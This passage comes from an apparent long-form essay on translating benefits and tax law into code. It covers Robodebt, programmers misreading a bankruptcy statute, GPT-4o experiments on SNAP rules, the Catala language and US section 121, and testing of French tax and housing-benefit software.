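Averaging gives the correct debt for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it can also miss a real debt when earnings are uneven. Under the same invented rule, someone who drew benefit all year, earned A$200 every second fortnight and reported none of it would owe 13 × A$50, or A$650. Their average income is A$100 a fortnight, so averaging gives a debt of zero.

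Many people who claim benefits have uneven earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, pointed out in The Conversation that many of them do not work standard full-time hours. Students are especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

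Officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. The tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected income averaging in many decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept using the method on everyone else. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims.

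The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and Holmes found it remarkable how little interest there had been in the scheme's legality. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the report also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, one of the bodies meant to catch such errors. SBS reported that Holmes advised the government to raise benefit payments rather than set up a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex. In September 2025 the government nevertheless agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

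### What a proof would have shown

If the Robodebt team had written a formal specification and used a proof assistant to check the program against it, the specification would have defined fortnightly income as annual income divided by 26, because the department had chosen that method. A program that did this division correctly would have passed, and the answer of A$5,850 in the example above would have been provably correct under that specification.

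The same would be true of Colorado's cancer rule if the specification had contained the same income and asset limits as the code. A solver checking the rules for contradictions would probably have found none either, because an extra condition makes fewer people eligible without conflicting with the other conditions.

A proof would have helped where programmers had a correct formal rule but coded it incorrectly. Some of Colorado's 900 errors may have been of this kind, but Citron does not separate them from the rest. A second specification, written by someone working directly from the statute, would have been more useful. A solver comparing the two versions of the Robodebt rule could quickly have found a case where their results differed, such as the worker who lost a job halfway through the year.

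But the Australian officials running Robodebt would have ignored that counterexample, as they had ignored advice and tribunal decisions against income averaging. The program did what they wanted, so checking the translation more carefully would not have changed their minds, and it took a court to stop them. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in American benefits systems more often to mistake or inattention, and an agency can fix an honest mistake once somebody points it out. Colorado's cancer rule falls in between, because it may have begun as an honest mistake but stayed in use for almost two years after a newspaper exposed it.

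### How programmers misread a statute

Better checks on translation can help with honest mistakes, and one experiment recorded how programmers make them. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn a short passage of the US Bankruptcy Code into a web questionnaire that tells people whether the passage applies to them. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six had a computer scientist and a law student. Every team finished before the five-hour limit.

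The passage lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel. They include debts for fraud, debts for child support and other family maintenance, and certain education debts, unless repaying the education debt would cause "undue hardship". With ∨ for "or", the rule for a single debt d is:

survives(d) ↔ fraud(d) ∨ support(d) ∨ (education(d) ∧ ¬hardship(d))

Courts agree that the rule applies to each debt separately, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan needs two answers. Only two of the 15 tools handled this correctly, one from the nine teams of computer scientists and one from the six mixed teams.

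Many of the faulty tools asked about the person when they should have asked about each debt. Once a user reported owing child support, for example, some tools asked nothing about other debts, so the user never learned that hardship might cancel a student loan. Several teams concluded that people could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in school. One participant said this didn't seem right but appeared to be what the text meant.

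The law students generally understood the passage, but much of its meaning got lost in the outlines or flowcharts they wrote for their partners to code, because many of these did not make clear what should happen after each answer. The programmers then treated these documents as binding. When one law student noticed that a tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer replied that the problem must lie in the outline, and the team left the tool as it was. This was an informal case of a program matching a bad specification. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

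Courts have two competing tests for the vague phrase "undue hardship", but none of the nine teams of computer scientists working without a law student used either. Six of these teams simply asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out. Five of the six teams that included a law student replaced the courts' wording with something stricter that was easier to code. Several law students replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. The sixth team told users to consult a lawyer, which was probably the most accurate advice any of the tools gave about undue hardship.

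The programmers remained confident despite all this. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 would have put their tool on a public legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks record its answers as official outcomes. Four of the six law students accepted the use on a website, but none accepted the use by court clerks.

The participants were students and recent graduates working for a few hours, in conditions closer to a weekend coding event than a state contract, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to large, well-funded projects. There were also too few teams to conclude that law students make no difference. The two successful teams suggest what helps. In one, the computer scientists disagreed about how the parts of the passage fitted together, so one of them looked it up. In the other, mixed team, the partners kept returning to the law, and the law student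 learned enough about the code to write instructions in a form close to a program.

### Language models and benefits policy

The Beeck Center and the Massive Data Institute at Georgetown University tested whether language models could do this kind of translation. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes their four experiments on SNAP and Medicaid rules from seven states. The main model was GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026, so the errors are now more instructive than the scores, which are mostly of historical interest.

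In the first experiment, chatbots answered eligibility questions without being given any documents. Their answers scored a little over 4 out of 5 for being current and specific to the state, but only about 3 for completeness. In the second, GPT-4o received extracts from official manuals and produced 228 answers. Average accuracy was above 4 out of 5 for every state and programme, but average completeness ranged from 1.74 to 3.16. One of the worst answers gave criteria for getting SNAP in Georgia that included being aged 53 to 59 and already receiving SNAP. The reviewers were not experts in the states' policies, so they may have missed subtler mistakes.

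The third experiment gave the model a handmade template with blanks for items such as income limits. Relying on its training alone, GPT-4o got every income and asset limit wrong for the three states tested. With extracts from the manuals, it filled in nearly everything correctly. One exception was Georgia's certification period, the length of time before a household must renew its benefits. The extracts lacked the relevant passage, and the model filled the blank with a wrong answer instead of leaving it empty.

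For the fourth experiment, GPT-4o wrote a program to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. The researchers compared three ways of asking:

| Instructions | Results | Did the program run? |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt with the policy text | Incorrect | Yes, but unstably |
| Detailed prompt with the policy text | Partly correct | Yes |
| Summary, then an outline of the logic, then code | Incorrect | No |

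Splitting the work into stages made things worse because each stage lost details that the next one needed. The summary stated that people aged 51 to 59 had to register, but left out the exemptions for those who were medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The outline exempted every carer, regardless of whom they cared for. The final program crashed because it used information that it had never collected. The crash was easy to notice, but a program that ran and wrongly exempted some carers could go uncorrected for years. Test cases written by policy experts would have been the obvious way to look for such errors, but the researchers had none.

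Some states are already trying AI in benefits administration. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, reports that one state claimed its system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. Citron could find the mistakes in Colorado's system by comparing its written rules with the statutes. If a system's rules exist only inside a trained model, auditors have no encoding to compare with the law and have to work from the system's decisions.

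## The US home-sale tax exclusion in Catala

Catala is a programming language for tax and benefits law, designed so that a reader can compare the code with the law directly. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each paragraph immediately below it. This extends the isomorphism of Bench-Capon and Coenen by putting the source and the encoding in one document. The layout is hard to maintain in ordinary programming languages, because statutes tend to state a general rule first and its exceptions pages later.

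Catala's way of handling this comes from Sarah Lawsky, a US tax law professor. Lawsky (2018), in *A Logic for Statutes*, argued that even when everyone agrees what a statute's words mean, applying it takes defeasible, or nonmonotonic, reasoning, as with the foundling rule in the British Nationality Act. Legal scholars have usually assumed that this step is simple deduction. One subsection of the US tax code, for example, excludes the profit on a home sale from income. Someone who reads only that subsection will conclude that a seller owes nothing, but will have to withdraw the conclusion on learning that the seller used the same exclusion for another house last year. Abreu and Greenstein (2018), in *Rules vs. Standards*, a review of Lawsky's essay, blame the neglect of this subject partly on a habit of treating tax provisions as rules to apply deductively.

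### Default logic and Catala's rule for exceptions

Lawsky proposed default logic as a better model. A rule in default logic has the form

a : b / c

and means "if a holds, and b is consistent with everything known, conclude c". For the swimming pool, a is "over 65", b is "has no season ticket" and c is "pays half price". As in Prolog, Ada gets the discount if nobody has recorded a ticket, and loses it if one turns up. A refinement called prioritized default logic also ranks the rules, so that one of them wins when several apply.

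Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, built the language around a simplified version of this logic. Its core construct is

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | condition :- value⟩

where e₁ to eₙ are exceptions, each of which can have exceptions of its own. The program evaluates the exceptions first, and there are three possible outcomes:

- No exception applies. The program uses the default value if the condition is true. If the condition is false, the rule produces nothing.
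- One exception applies. The program uses its value and ignores the default.
- Two or more exceptions apply. The program stops and reports a conflict.

Catala's user guide uses an invented tax code to show how two exceptions can conflict. The normal rate is 20%. Article 3 lowers it to 15% for people with two or more children, and Article 4 exempts people who earn less than $10,000. For a parent of two who earns $9,000, both exceptions apply and neither has priority, so the program stops and prints the two conflicting lines with their article numbers. In classical logic, the same contradiction would allow a proof of any tax amount. The guide resolves the conflict by making Article 4 an exception to Article 3, a choice it calls a "legal decision", because Article 4 comes later and is more favorable to the taxpayer.

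The compiler, which turns Catala into ordinary code, does not check for such conflicts. It accepts the program with the two unranked exceptions, and the error appears only when someone runs a case that triggers both. A missing rule can also go unnoticed, because Catala treats a true/false condition as false unless a rule makes it true. If the encoder forgets one way to qualify for a status, the program answers "no" for people who qualify only that way, as it would in Prolog. Amounts of money have no such default, so the program stops if no definition applies.

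In prioritized default logic, a program works out the ranking of rules while it runs. The team first built Catala that way and found the result nearly impossible to explain. All the US and French statutes they had examined used a fixed order of rules and exceptions, so they had the encoder write that order into the code.

### Section 121, text and code

The team's main example was section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their main home exclude some of the profit from their taxable income. Protzenko told Communications of the ACM that the section has "like nine layers of exceptions". Tax law is otherwise well suited to formalization. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, it produces a specific amount due, and much of it describes the consequences of what people have already done instead of telling them what to do.

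Subsection (a) sets two tests. During the five years before the sale, the seller must have owned the home for at least two years in total, and must have used it as a principal residence for at least two years in total. Subsection (b) then limits the exclusion. In condensed form, with the law paraphrased and the variable names shortened, the start of it looks like this in Catala:

```
(b)(1)     The exclusion is at most $250,000.

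           definition gain_cap equals $250,000

(b)(2)(A)  On a joint return the maximum is $500,000 if either
           spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the use
           test, and neither is barred by paragraph (3).

           exception definition gain_cap under condition
                 joint_return
             and (owned_1 or owned_2)
             and (used_1 and used_2)
             and not barred_1 and not barred_2
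           consequence equals $500,000
```

Paragraph (3) bars anyone who used the exclusion for another sale in the previous two years. The word "exception" gives the second definition priority over the first. If the encoder left it out, the program would still compile, but it would stop with a conflict whenever a couple qualified for $500,000.

Couples who file jointly but fail the conditions in (A) come under (b)(2)(B). Their limit is the sum of the limits each spouse would have if unmarried, and each spouse is treated as owning the home for as long as either did. The Catala code runs the calculation for a single person twice and adds the results.

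Suppose a couple makes a profit of $480,000. The wife has owned the home for ten years, both spouses have lived there for the last three, and neither has sold another home. They meet every condition in (A), so their limit is $500,000 and they owe no tax on the sale. If the husband had moved in only a year before the sale, (A) would fail because he would not meet the use test. Under (B), the wife's limit would be $250,000 and the husband's would be zero, leaving $480,000 − $250,000 = $230,000 to be taxed. (This assumes that they are not selling because of a job change or another reason that the law treats more generously.)

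A programmer and a lawyer write Catala code together. The programmer transcribes each paragraph of the law while the lawyer explains it and checks the result. Merigoux and colleagues worked through section 121 as far as paragraph (b)(4), about 15% of the section, in four two-hour sessions with specialists in US tax law. The work was slow because they considered every situation that could arise. For example, Catala required them to express two years as a number of days, and they chose 730 because a regulation counts a year as 365 days. They also had to decide whether the two years of ownership and the two years of use must coincide. The law doesn't require this, so the code keeps a separate list of periods for each.

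Working in pairs is meant to avoid the problem in Escher and colleagues' experiment, where programmers coded from a law student's outline and treated it as binding. Merigoux and colleagues found a similar division of labour in French government agencies, whose programmers often never went back to the statute. Lawyers also helped choose Catala's keywords. Liane Huttner, a lawyer on the project, explained that the people who write laws have to be able to understand the software, and that teaching them Python would be complicated (Observatoire de l'IA, Panthéon-Sorbonne, *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*).

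### "Or" in place of "and"

Now suppose the encoder types (used_1 or used_2) where the code should have (used_1 and used_2). It would be an easy slip to make, because the line above correctly contains "or". The program still compiles, since both words join two true/false values into one. The results for a profit of $480,000 are:

| Spouses who meet the use test | Limit under the law | Limit with the error | Taxable profit under the law | Taxable profit with the error |
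|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| One | $250,000 | $500,000 | $230,000 | $0 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $480,000 | $480,000 |

The two versions differ only for couples in which exactly one spouse has lived in the home long enough, and even then the tax changes only if the profit is over $250,000. Tests on single sellers and long-married couples would pass. The couples who benefit also have no reason to complain, like the Colorado students who received food stamps by mistake.

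GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, made a broader version of this mistake when Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz had it translate section 121 into Prolog (*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, 2025). Its program let one spouse's history of ownership and use satisfy the tests for both spouses.

### What the team proved in F*

The compiler translates a Catala program in several steps. Merigoux and colleagues used the proof assistant F* to verify the last major step, which translates a small language built around the angle-bracket construct into a conventional functional language. They considered this step the most delicate because conventional languages have nothing like Catala's rule for exceptions. The compiler therefore has to generate code that tries each exception in turn and counts how many produce a value.

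They proved that this step turns a well-typed expression, one that never mixes up dates, amounts and conditions, into another well-typed expression. They also proved that the translation gives the same result, meaning that if an expression e evaluates to v, then the translation of e evaluates to the translation of v.

The proof took about 3,500 lines and one person-month. The team proved that whenever the original program takes a step, the translations of the program before and after that step eventually reach a common form. The claim about final results follows from this. The usual compiler theorem, that the translated program can imitate each step of the original, unexpectedly turned out to be false here, because the translated program delays evaluating an exception until it needs the result.

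The proof does not cover some features of the language or the earlier steps, which gather definitions scattered across the statute and arrange them into a tree of defaults and exceptions. It also does not cover the compiler that people run, a separate program of about 13,000 lines. The verified step takes up about 100 lines in both the compiler and the proof, and the team checked that the two versions matched by reading them side by side, the same kind of comparison that a lawyer makes between statute and code.

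The two theorems cover only the translation of Catala into other code, not whether the Catala program matches section 121. They hold for every well-typed expression in the small language, including the one produced by typing "or" in the use test. For that program, the second theorem guarantees that the translation preserves the wrong limit of $500,000. Discover Magazine's *Programming Language Converts Laws Into 'Provably Correct' Computer Code* suggests a broader guarantee, as does the Catala paper's abstract, which calls the output "correct-by-construction".

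### What side-by-side reading catches and misses

In principle, the layout should make a wrong "or" easy to spot, because the statute's words "both spouses" are just above it. A missed paragraph should also stand out, since it would have no code below it. Legalese's *Default Reasoning and Exceptions*, documentation for another language for law, argues that merging several provisions into one formula makes review harder, because the reviewer must check a logical transformation as well as a transcription.

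There is little evidence that reviewers notice such errors. Merigoux and colleagues showed the code for subsection (a) to 18 law students at a Paris university, none of whom had programmed before. The team had deliberately put a ≥ sign in place of ≤. The students heard a short introduction to the project and to section 121, read the code for ten minutes and answered a questionnaire. They answered it again after 15 minutes of questions and discussion. In the second round, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of those seven spotted the error.

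The team found this very encouraging after a two-hour session, but acknowledged that the study lacked scientific rigour. French students with no training in US tax law were also at a disadvantage. Still, this layout should be best at exposing errors like a reversed sign in a single short passage, and five people were willing to certify the code without noticing the error.

Experts also make such mistakes. In the invented tax code in Catala's guide, Article 4 exempts people earning "less than $10,000", but the Catala code directly below it exempts people earning $10,000 *or less*. A childless person who earns exactly $10,000 would owe $2,000 under the article and nothing under the Catala code.

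It is harder still to notice what a distant provision does to a paragraph that looks correct. The Treasury regulation *26 CFR 1.121-3* has an example about a couple called H and W. H has owned and lived in a house since 1996. W moves in when they marry in January 1999, and a year later H sells the house because W's place of work has changed. W has lived there for only 12 of the required 24 months, so (b)(2)(A) fails. An encoding that ends at paragraph (b)(4), as the 2021 one did, would give them H's $250,000 and nothing for W. But subsection (c) grants a partial exclusion to people who have to sell early for certain reasons, and under the regulation W gets half the usual amount:

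250,000 + (12 ÷ 24) × 250,000 = $375,000

Even if every line of the shorter encoding matched the paragraph above it, the answer for H and W would still be $125,000 too low. The team said that their encoding was unfinished. Reviewing a finished one would also require knowing the regulations, because they define which job changes count. Under one rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a move qualifies automatically if the new workplace is at least 50 miles farther from the home than the old one was.

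Some provisions depend on others without citing them. Notes from 2018 on Lawsky's 2017 article *Formalizing the Code* distinguish explicit cross-references, such as "as defined in section 368(c)", from definitions that depend implicitly on earlier language. A reviewer can follow a cross-reference, but has to know the statute well to notice an implicit dependency.

Whether one sale qualifies for the exclusion can depend on another sale. The eCFR describes a taxpayer, B, who lives in a Virginia house in 1999, 2000 and 2003 and in a Maine house in 2001 and 2002. In 2003, B can use the exclusion for either house but not both. If B sold both and a clerk ran the program separately for each sale without entering the other, even a faithful encoding would exclude both profits.

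A second encoding can reveal errors of this kind. Yadamsuren and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5, compare GPT-4o's Prolog rules with encodings of section 121 that Lawsky had published. Besides the mistake about spouses, the comparison found three other faults, two of them in the partial exclusion in subsection (c). That exclusion depends on the shortest of three periods: how long the seller owned the home, how long they used it, and how long ago they last claimed the exclusion. GPT-4o's rules counted only use. A tenant who rented a home for a year, bought it and had to move six months later should get 6/24 of $250,000, or $62,500, but would get 18/24, or $187,500, if only use counted. The rules also reduced the exclusion for anyone who sold because of a job change, even people who had lived in the home long enough for the full amount.

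Prolog's error messages had caught only faults in the form of the code, such as bad syntax. After the repairs, the program passed correctness tests and gave the same answers every time. It also agreed with Lawsky's results, but this is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because the researchers had used Lawsky's encodings to correct the program.

### When the statute allows two answers

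The fourth fault was that GPT-4o's rules contained only one of the two readings that subsection (c) allows. Subsection (c) reduces the dollar limit under paragraph (1) or (2) of subsection (b), "whichever is applicable". For H and W, this could mean working out each spouse's limit separately and adding the results, which gives $375,000, or reducing the couple's $500,000 limit once.

Under the second reading, the statute doesn't say whose time counts when H and W qualify for different lengths of time. Using W's 12 months gives $250,000, and using H's full 24 gives $500,000. Averaging the two gives 18 months and $375,000, the same as the first reading. These two methods always agree, because multiplying the average of the spouses' fractions by $500,000 is the same as multiplying each fraction by $250,000 and adding the results. If H and W had made $480,000 on the house, they would pay tax on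 $230,000 using W's time, $105,000 using the average, or nothing using H's time.

Lawsky demonstrated the problem with Z3, an SMT solver, by encoding both readings and searching for facts on which they differ. Yadamsuren and colleagues later mapped where this happens. If one spouse fully qualifies, the other falls short with m months, and the joint reading uses the shorter period, the limits are:

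Separate: 250,000 + 250,000 × m/24

Joint: 500,000 × m/24

The gap is $250,000 × (1 − m/24), or almost $240,000 when m is 1. It shrinks every month and reaches zero at 24 months. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to find inconsistencies in the section, it missed this problem in two of three attempts. It succeeded only when they pointed it to the words "whichever is applicable".

Lawyers have conventions for dealing with provisions that seem to conflict. *SSRN Review & Roundup* (Marks, 2026), a review of Lawsky's latest article, lists several: a specific rule beats a general one, a later rule beats an earlier one, and an exception beats the rule it qualifies. A demand for $10 and another for $20 can both apply if the first is read as a minimum. None of these helps with section 121, because Congress enacted its paragraphs together and at the same level of detail. The Treasury and the Internal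 Revenue Service chose the separate sums. That usually favours taxpayers, so hardly anyone can challenge it in court.

A programmer can follow the Treasury here, but other conflicts have no official answer. Lawsky (2026), in *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, argues that Congress, the courts and the agencies should resolve them, and that code should represent the law as those bodies have settled it. On this view, a programmer who finds an unresolved conflict should flag it, and a language for law should make it difficult to do anything else. Catala helps because it does not choose between two definitions of equal rank.

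Catala can report a conflict between two readings only if somebody has written both definitions. GPT-4o's rules used the separate sums, which happens to be the official reading, and nothing in them showed that there was a choice. A Catala encoder who missed the second reading would write a program that runs without a conflict. Morse (2017) raised a similar concern about people who draft statutes in *When the Life of the Law is Logic*. To decide correctly whether a term like "primary residence" is ambiguous, they may need to understand the limits of their own knowledge as well as home ownership.

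Marks would like drafters to use Catala before a bill becomes law, while conflicts are still easy to fix. Catala is easiest to use this way for a new statute written as a whole. Most tax bills amend a few words of an existing section, and a drafter would need an encoding of every provision those words affect before testing them.

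## French taxes and benefits: testing code against the state's own results

French agencies have calculated taxes and benefits by computer for decades, so anyone who encodes the same rules again can compare results with theirs. Differential testing means running two implementations on the same cases and investigating every case where their results differ. If the swimming pool replaces its ticketing software, the manager can run last year's visitors through both programs without first working out the correct prices. When the programs charge a visitor different prices, either one of them is wrong or the notice allows two readings, and the manager can ask the council about that specific visitor.

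Researchers, mostly at Inria, France's national computer science institute, have rebuilt the state's calculations for income tax, family benefits and housing benefits. The three projects exposed different kinds of error, not always by comparing test results.

### Rebuilding the income tax compiler

The French tax authority, the DGFiP, writes its income tax rules in M, a language it designed in 1990. After repeated requests from the public, it published most of these rules, about 92,000 lines for 2018, but they were not enough to reproduce anyone's tax. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) report in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* that 35,000 lines of C code were missing. This code runs the M rules repeatedly with different inputs. The DGFiP started adding it in 1995 because M could not handle calculations that involve several years' returns, and the authority lacked the expertise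 to extend the language. It kept the C code secret for fear that someone could exploit security flaws in it.

The team also had to work out exactly what M's instructions do, which took more than a year. A box that a taxpayer leaves blank has the value "undef" (undefined), not zero. Comparing undef with a number gives undef, and so does an "if" whose condition is undef. But adding undef to a number treats undef as zero. In the team's simplified example, a rule gives a larger tax break to households where "children + 0 > 2" and a minimum break to all others. Without the apparently pointless "+ 0", a childless couple who left the box blank would get an undefined tax break instead of the minimum.

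M also rounds positive amounts by adding 0.50005 and dropping the fraction, so €10.49996 becomes €11, whereas ordinary rounding gives €10.

At first the researchers could only enter invented households into the DGFiP's simplified online simulator and adjust their account of M to fit the results. This work made them credible enough that the DGFiP let them read its compiler's source code in its offices, provided they took nothing away. They then built Mlang, an open-source compiler for M, and a small companion language to replace the secret C code.

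Lawyers write the authority's test cases by hand every year. Merigoux and colleagues extracted 476 usable ones, and Mlang matched the authority's result on all of them. It also matched on 1,267 variants made by randomly changing the official cases, but these were too similar to the originals to test much that was new. The team then used a fuzzer, which generates inputs automatically and keeps those that reach new parts of a program. Fuzzers normally look for crashes, so the team made theirs treat every valid household as a crash in order to collect them. It produced about 30,000 households, which the team cut to 275. These reached calculations that the official tests had missed and exposed a few bugs in Mlang.

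The perfect score does not cover taxes adjusted after an audit, because the DGFiP did not share those tests. It is still strong evidence that Mlang runs the M rules the same way as the old system, but much weaker evidence that the rules follow the 3,500-page tax code, because both systems run the same rules. If a line of M misstates a tax credit, Mlang will reproduce the error. Only the lawyers' test cases could reflect a separate reading of the law.

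### A bug in family benefits that the tests missed

For family benefits, the Catala team encoded the law itself, so a comparison with the state's results could also reveal misreadings of the law. The benefit amount depends on the number of dependent children, household income and where the family lives, among other things. The rules are in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The Catala version is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law.

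Merigoux and colleagues ran test cases through their program and the state's online simulator and found no differences. (They could not compare results for children in the custody of social services, because the simulator left that situation out.) Then they read the simulator's code, 365 lines of Python in an open-source project called OpenFisca, and found a bug. Article L755-12 lifts the income cap on family benefits for one-child families in France's overseas territories, but OpenFisca applied the cap to them. If capped(f) means that the cap applies to family f, the two versions compare roughly like this:

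Law: capped(f) ↔ ¬(overseas(f) ∧ children(f) = 1)

OpenFisca: capped(f) for every family f

The results differ only for families who live overseas, have exactly one child and earn enough for the cap to matter. The test cases apparently included no such family. The article's wording showed which program was right, and OpenFisca's code was corrected after the team reported the bug.

The bug was in a simulator that estimates benefits for families, although the team described it as a bug in the official implementation. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, calculates payments with a separate system called CRISTAL, which the comparison did not include.

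### Housing benefits

The team's next project aimed to replicate CRISTAL, software that an agency was already using. In *Experience report*, Merigoux contrasts this with most earlier encodings of law, which were new programs. Housing benefits go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year. Their calculation involves six methods and many special cases.

Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, explain why they wrote their own version. CNAF had published CRISTAL's code, but it was in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, and they found it unreadable. A newer program for the same benefits was unpublished and used a proprietary Oracle language. So the team could not check CNAF's code by reading it, which is how they had checked OpenFisca.

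They collected 106 pages of legislation and regulations and wrote about 7,000 lines of Catala. The code and legal text together came to 285 pages. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours coding together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. That is quick for a benefit of this size, although the total does not include testing by an agency or maintenance as the law changes.

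Some of the errors they found were in the law. One government order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and an order was missing a table of parameters. The team reported both problems, and the government corrected them in July 2022. If CRISTAL already used the right amount, its results would have differed from those of a program that faithfully encoded the printed order, even though neither program had a coding error.

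The questions on the online application form caused other problems. The form asked for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because this made the calculation easier to program. It also simplified family situations in a way that could confuse people. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, an article on the same project, calls such decisions "micro-choices" that had gone unnoticed. Differential testing would not reveal that an applicant had misunderstood the form, because both programs would receive the same wrong facts.

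The researchers also interviewed ten government officials and learned that engineers at the housing ministry, not lawyers, write the calculation rules. Officials rewrite a rule if CNAF says it cannot be programmed. The ministries that supervise CNAF have no access to its source code and lack the expertise to inspect it, so they would struggle to notice when the code departs from the rules they wrote.

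### A test for every branch

Hand-picked tests can easily miss an unusual combination, such as a well-off family with one child in an overseas territory. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) describes a tool that chooses tests by examining the conditions in a Catala program. It uses concolic execution, a name that combines "concrete" and "symbolic". The tool runs the program on actual values and records each condition it meets as a formula. It then reverses the last condition, uses an SMT solver to find inputs that satisfy the new set of formulas, and runs the program again. It continues until it has explored every path it can reach. This works well for Catala because programs for such laws contain no loops, and loops can make the number of paths infinite.

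Their example is an invented income tax of 20%. The rate falls to 10% for households with low incomes and to 15% for those with three or more children. CUTECat starts with no income and no children, so the condition "income ≤ $10,000" is true and "children ≥ 3" is false. Reversing the second condition produces a household with three children. Reversing the income condition then leads to two more cases:

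| Income | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 10% rate, tax of $0 |
| $0 | 3 | Conflict between the two exceptions |
| $10,000.01 | 2 | 20% rate, tax of $2,000 |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | 15% rate, tax of $1,500 |

Catala reports a conflict between exceptions only when someone runs a case that triggers it, and CUTECat finds such cases automatically. CUTECat can also find situations where no rule supplies a value, and crashes such as division by zero. It doesn't need to know the correct results to find these errors, because the program stops with an error in each case. A lawyer must still decide which exception should apply.

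In 6 hours and 37 minutes, CUTECat generated 186,390 tests of the full housing benefits program for tenants. It found one conflict, which arises when someone rents a single bedroom and shares it with roommates. Merigoux had already found this by hand while writing the code and had asked the relevant agencies about it, but they thought the situation unlikely and gave no ruling. Some of the tests described impossible households, such as overseas families in a housing zone that, as far as the researchers knew, does not exist overseas. Lawyers can help programmers rule these out.

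Because mature programs contain few conflicts, Goutagny and colleagues also planted errors in 20 copies of the housing code. They removed or duplicated exceptions, or reversed the condition on a default rule. CUTECat found all 20 errors, taking 0.55 seconds on average. But the researchers had checked that each planted error would make the program stop on some input, so the experiment did not measure how well the tool finds errors that produce a wrong amount.

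The tax example contains an error of that kind. Its Article 3 gives the 10% rate to people earning "less than $10,000", but the code gives it to those earning $10,000 or less, the same mistake as in Catala's user guide. A childless household with exactly $10,000 should pay $2,000, but the program calculates $1,000. CUTECat's four tests cover every branch but miss this error because none uses an income of exactly $10,000. An option that picks round numbers, intended to help lawyers check results by hand, would move the third and fourth tests further from the boundary.

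A lawyer also couldn't realistically check the amounts in 186,390 tests, which would take about 3,100 hours at one minute each. With differential testing, CNAF could run the same households through CRISTAL, and lawyers would need to examine only those for which the results differed. A similar comparison has already caught a bug in Catala itself. On some of CUTECat's inputs, Catala's Python version rounded numbers slightly differently from the main interpreter, and the team fixed the bug. The F* proof of Catala's compiler had not covered that part of the software.

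### One month after 31 January

CUTECat only partly supports calculations with dates, which matter a great deal in benefits law. Adding a month to 31 January gives 31 February, which does not exist, and software deals with this in different ways. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, compared several widely used programs:

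| Method | 31 January 2023 plus one month |
|---|---|
| Round down to the last valid day (Java's standard library) | 28 February |
| Round up to the next valid day | 1 March |
| Carry the extra days into March (the "date" command in GNU Coreutils) | 3 March |
| Refuse to add months (Python's standard library) | No answer |

Catala originally used a library that gave 3 March as the date one month after 31 January in a non-leap year. The library gave 1 March as the date one month after 1 February, so someone who started a day later got a deadline two days earlier. Spreadsheet functions can also contradict each other. For a person born on 29 February 2004, one Google Sheets function gives 28 February 2022 as the date 18 years later, but another counts only 17 full years between those two dates.

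The right way to round a date depends on the law. France's code of civil procedure requires rounding down when calculating a deadline, but other laws may use a different rule or not mention rounding. Catala now stops with an error when it needs to round a date, unless the encoder has specified which way to round.

The team used F* to prove general facts about their new date library. For example, if a program always rounds in the same direction, a later starting date never leads to an earlier result. Other seemingly obvious properties turned out to be false. Adding one month to 31 March and then another gives 30 May or 1 June, depending on the rounding, but adding two months at once gives 31 May. A programmer who simplifies "one month plus one month" to "two months" can therefore change someone's deadline. The proofs do not determine which of these dates the law requires.

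Monat and colleagues looked for places where rounding matters by comparing two versions of the same program, one that rounds up and one that rounds down. Their tool considers all possible dates together and looks for comparisons whose results could differ between the two versions. It found two in the housing benefits code. The team then did part of the work by hand and found 16 more, ten of which could cause trouble only for dates before 2023.

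One of the two shows how a one-day ambiguity can become a four-week difference. The code adds two years to a birth date and then moves to the first day of the resulting month. For a child born on 29 February 2020, the result has to be rounded because 2022 has no 29 February. Rounding down to 28 February gives a cut-off of 1 February, while rounding up to 1 March gives a cut-off of 1 March. The program's answer therefore depends on the rounding method throughout February 2022.

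For age conditions, the team chose to round up and tried to contact the agencies for clarification. They thought it would be better to calculate the result both ways and give the applicant the more favourable one, in line with how France generally interprets social security law.

### Errors that both programs share

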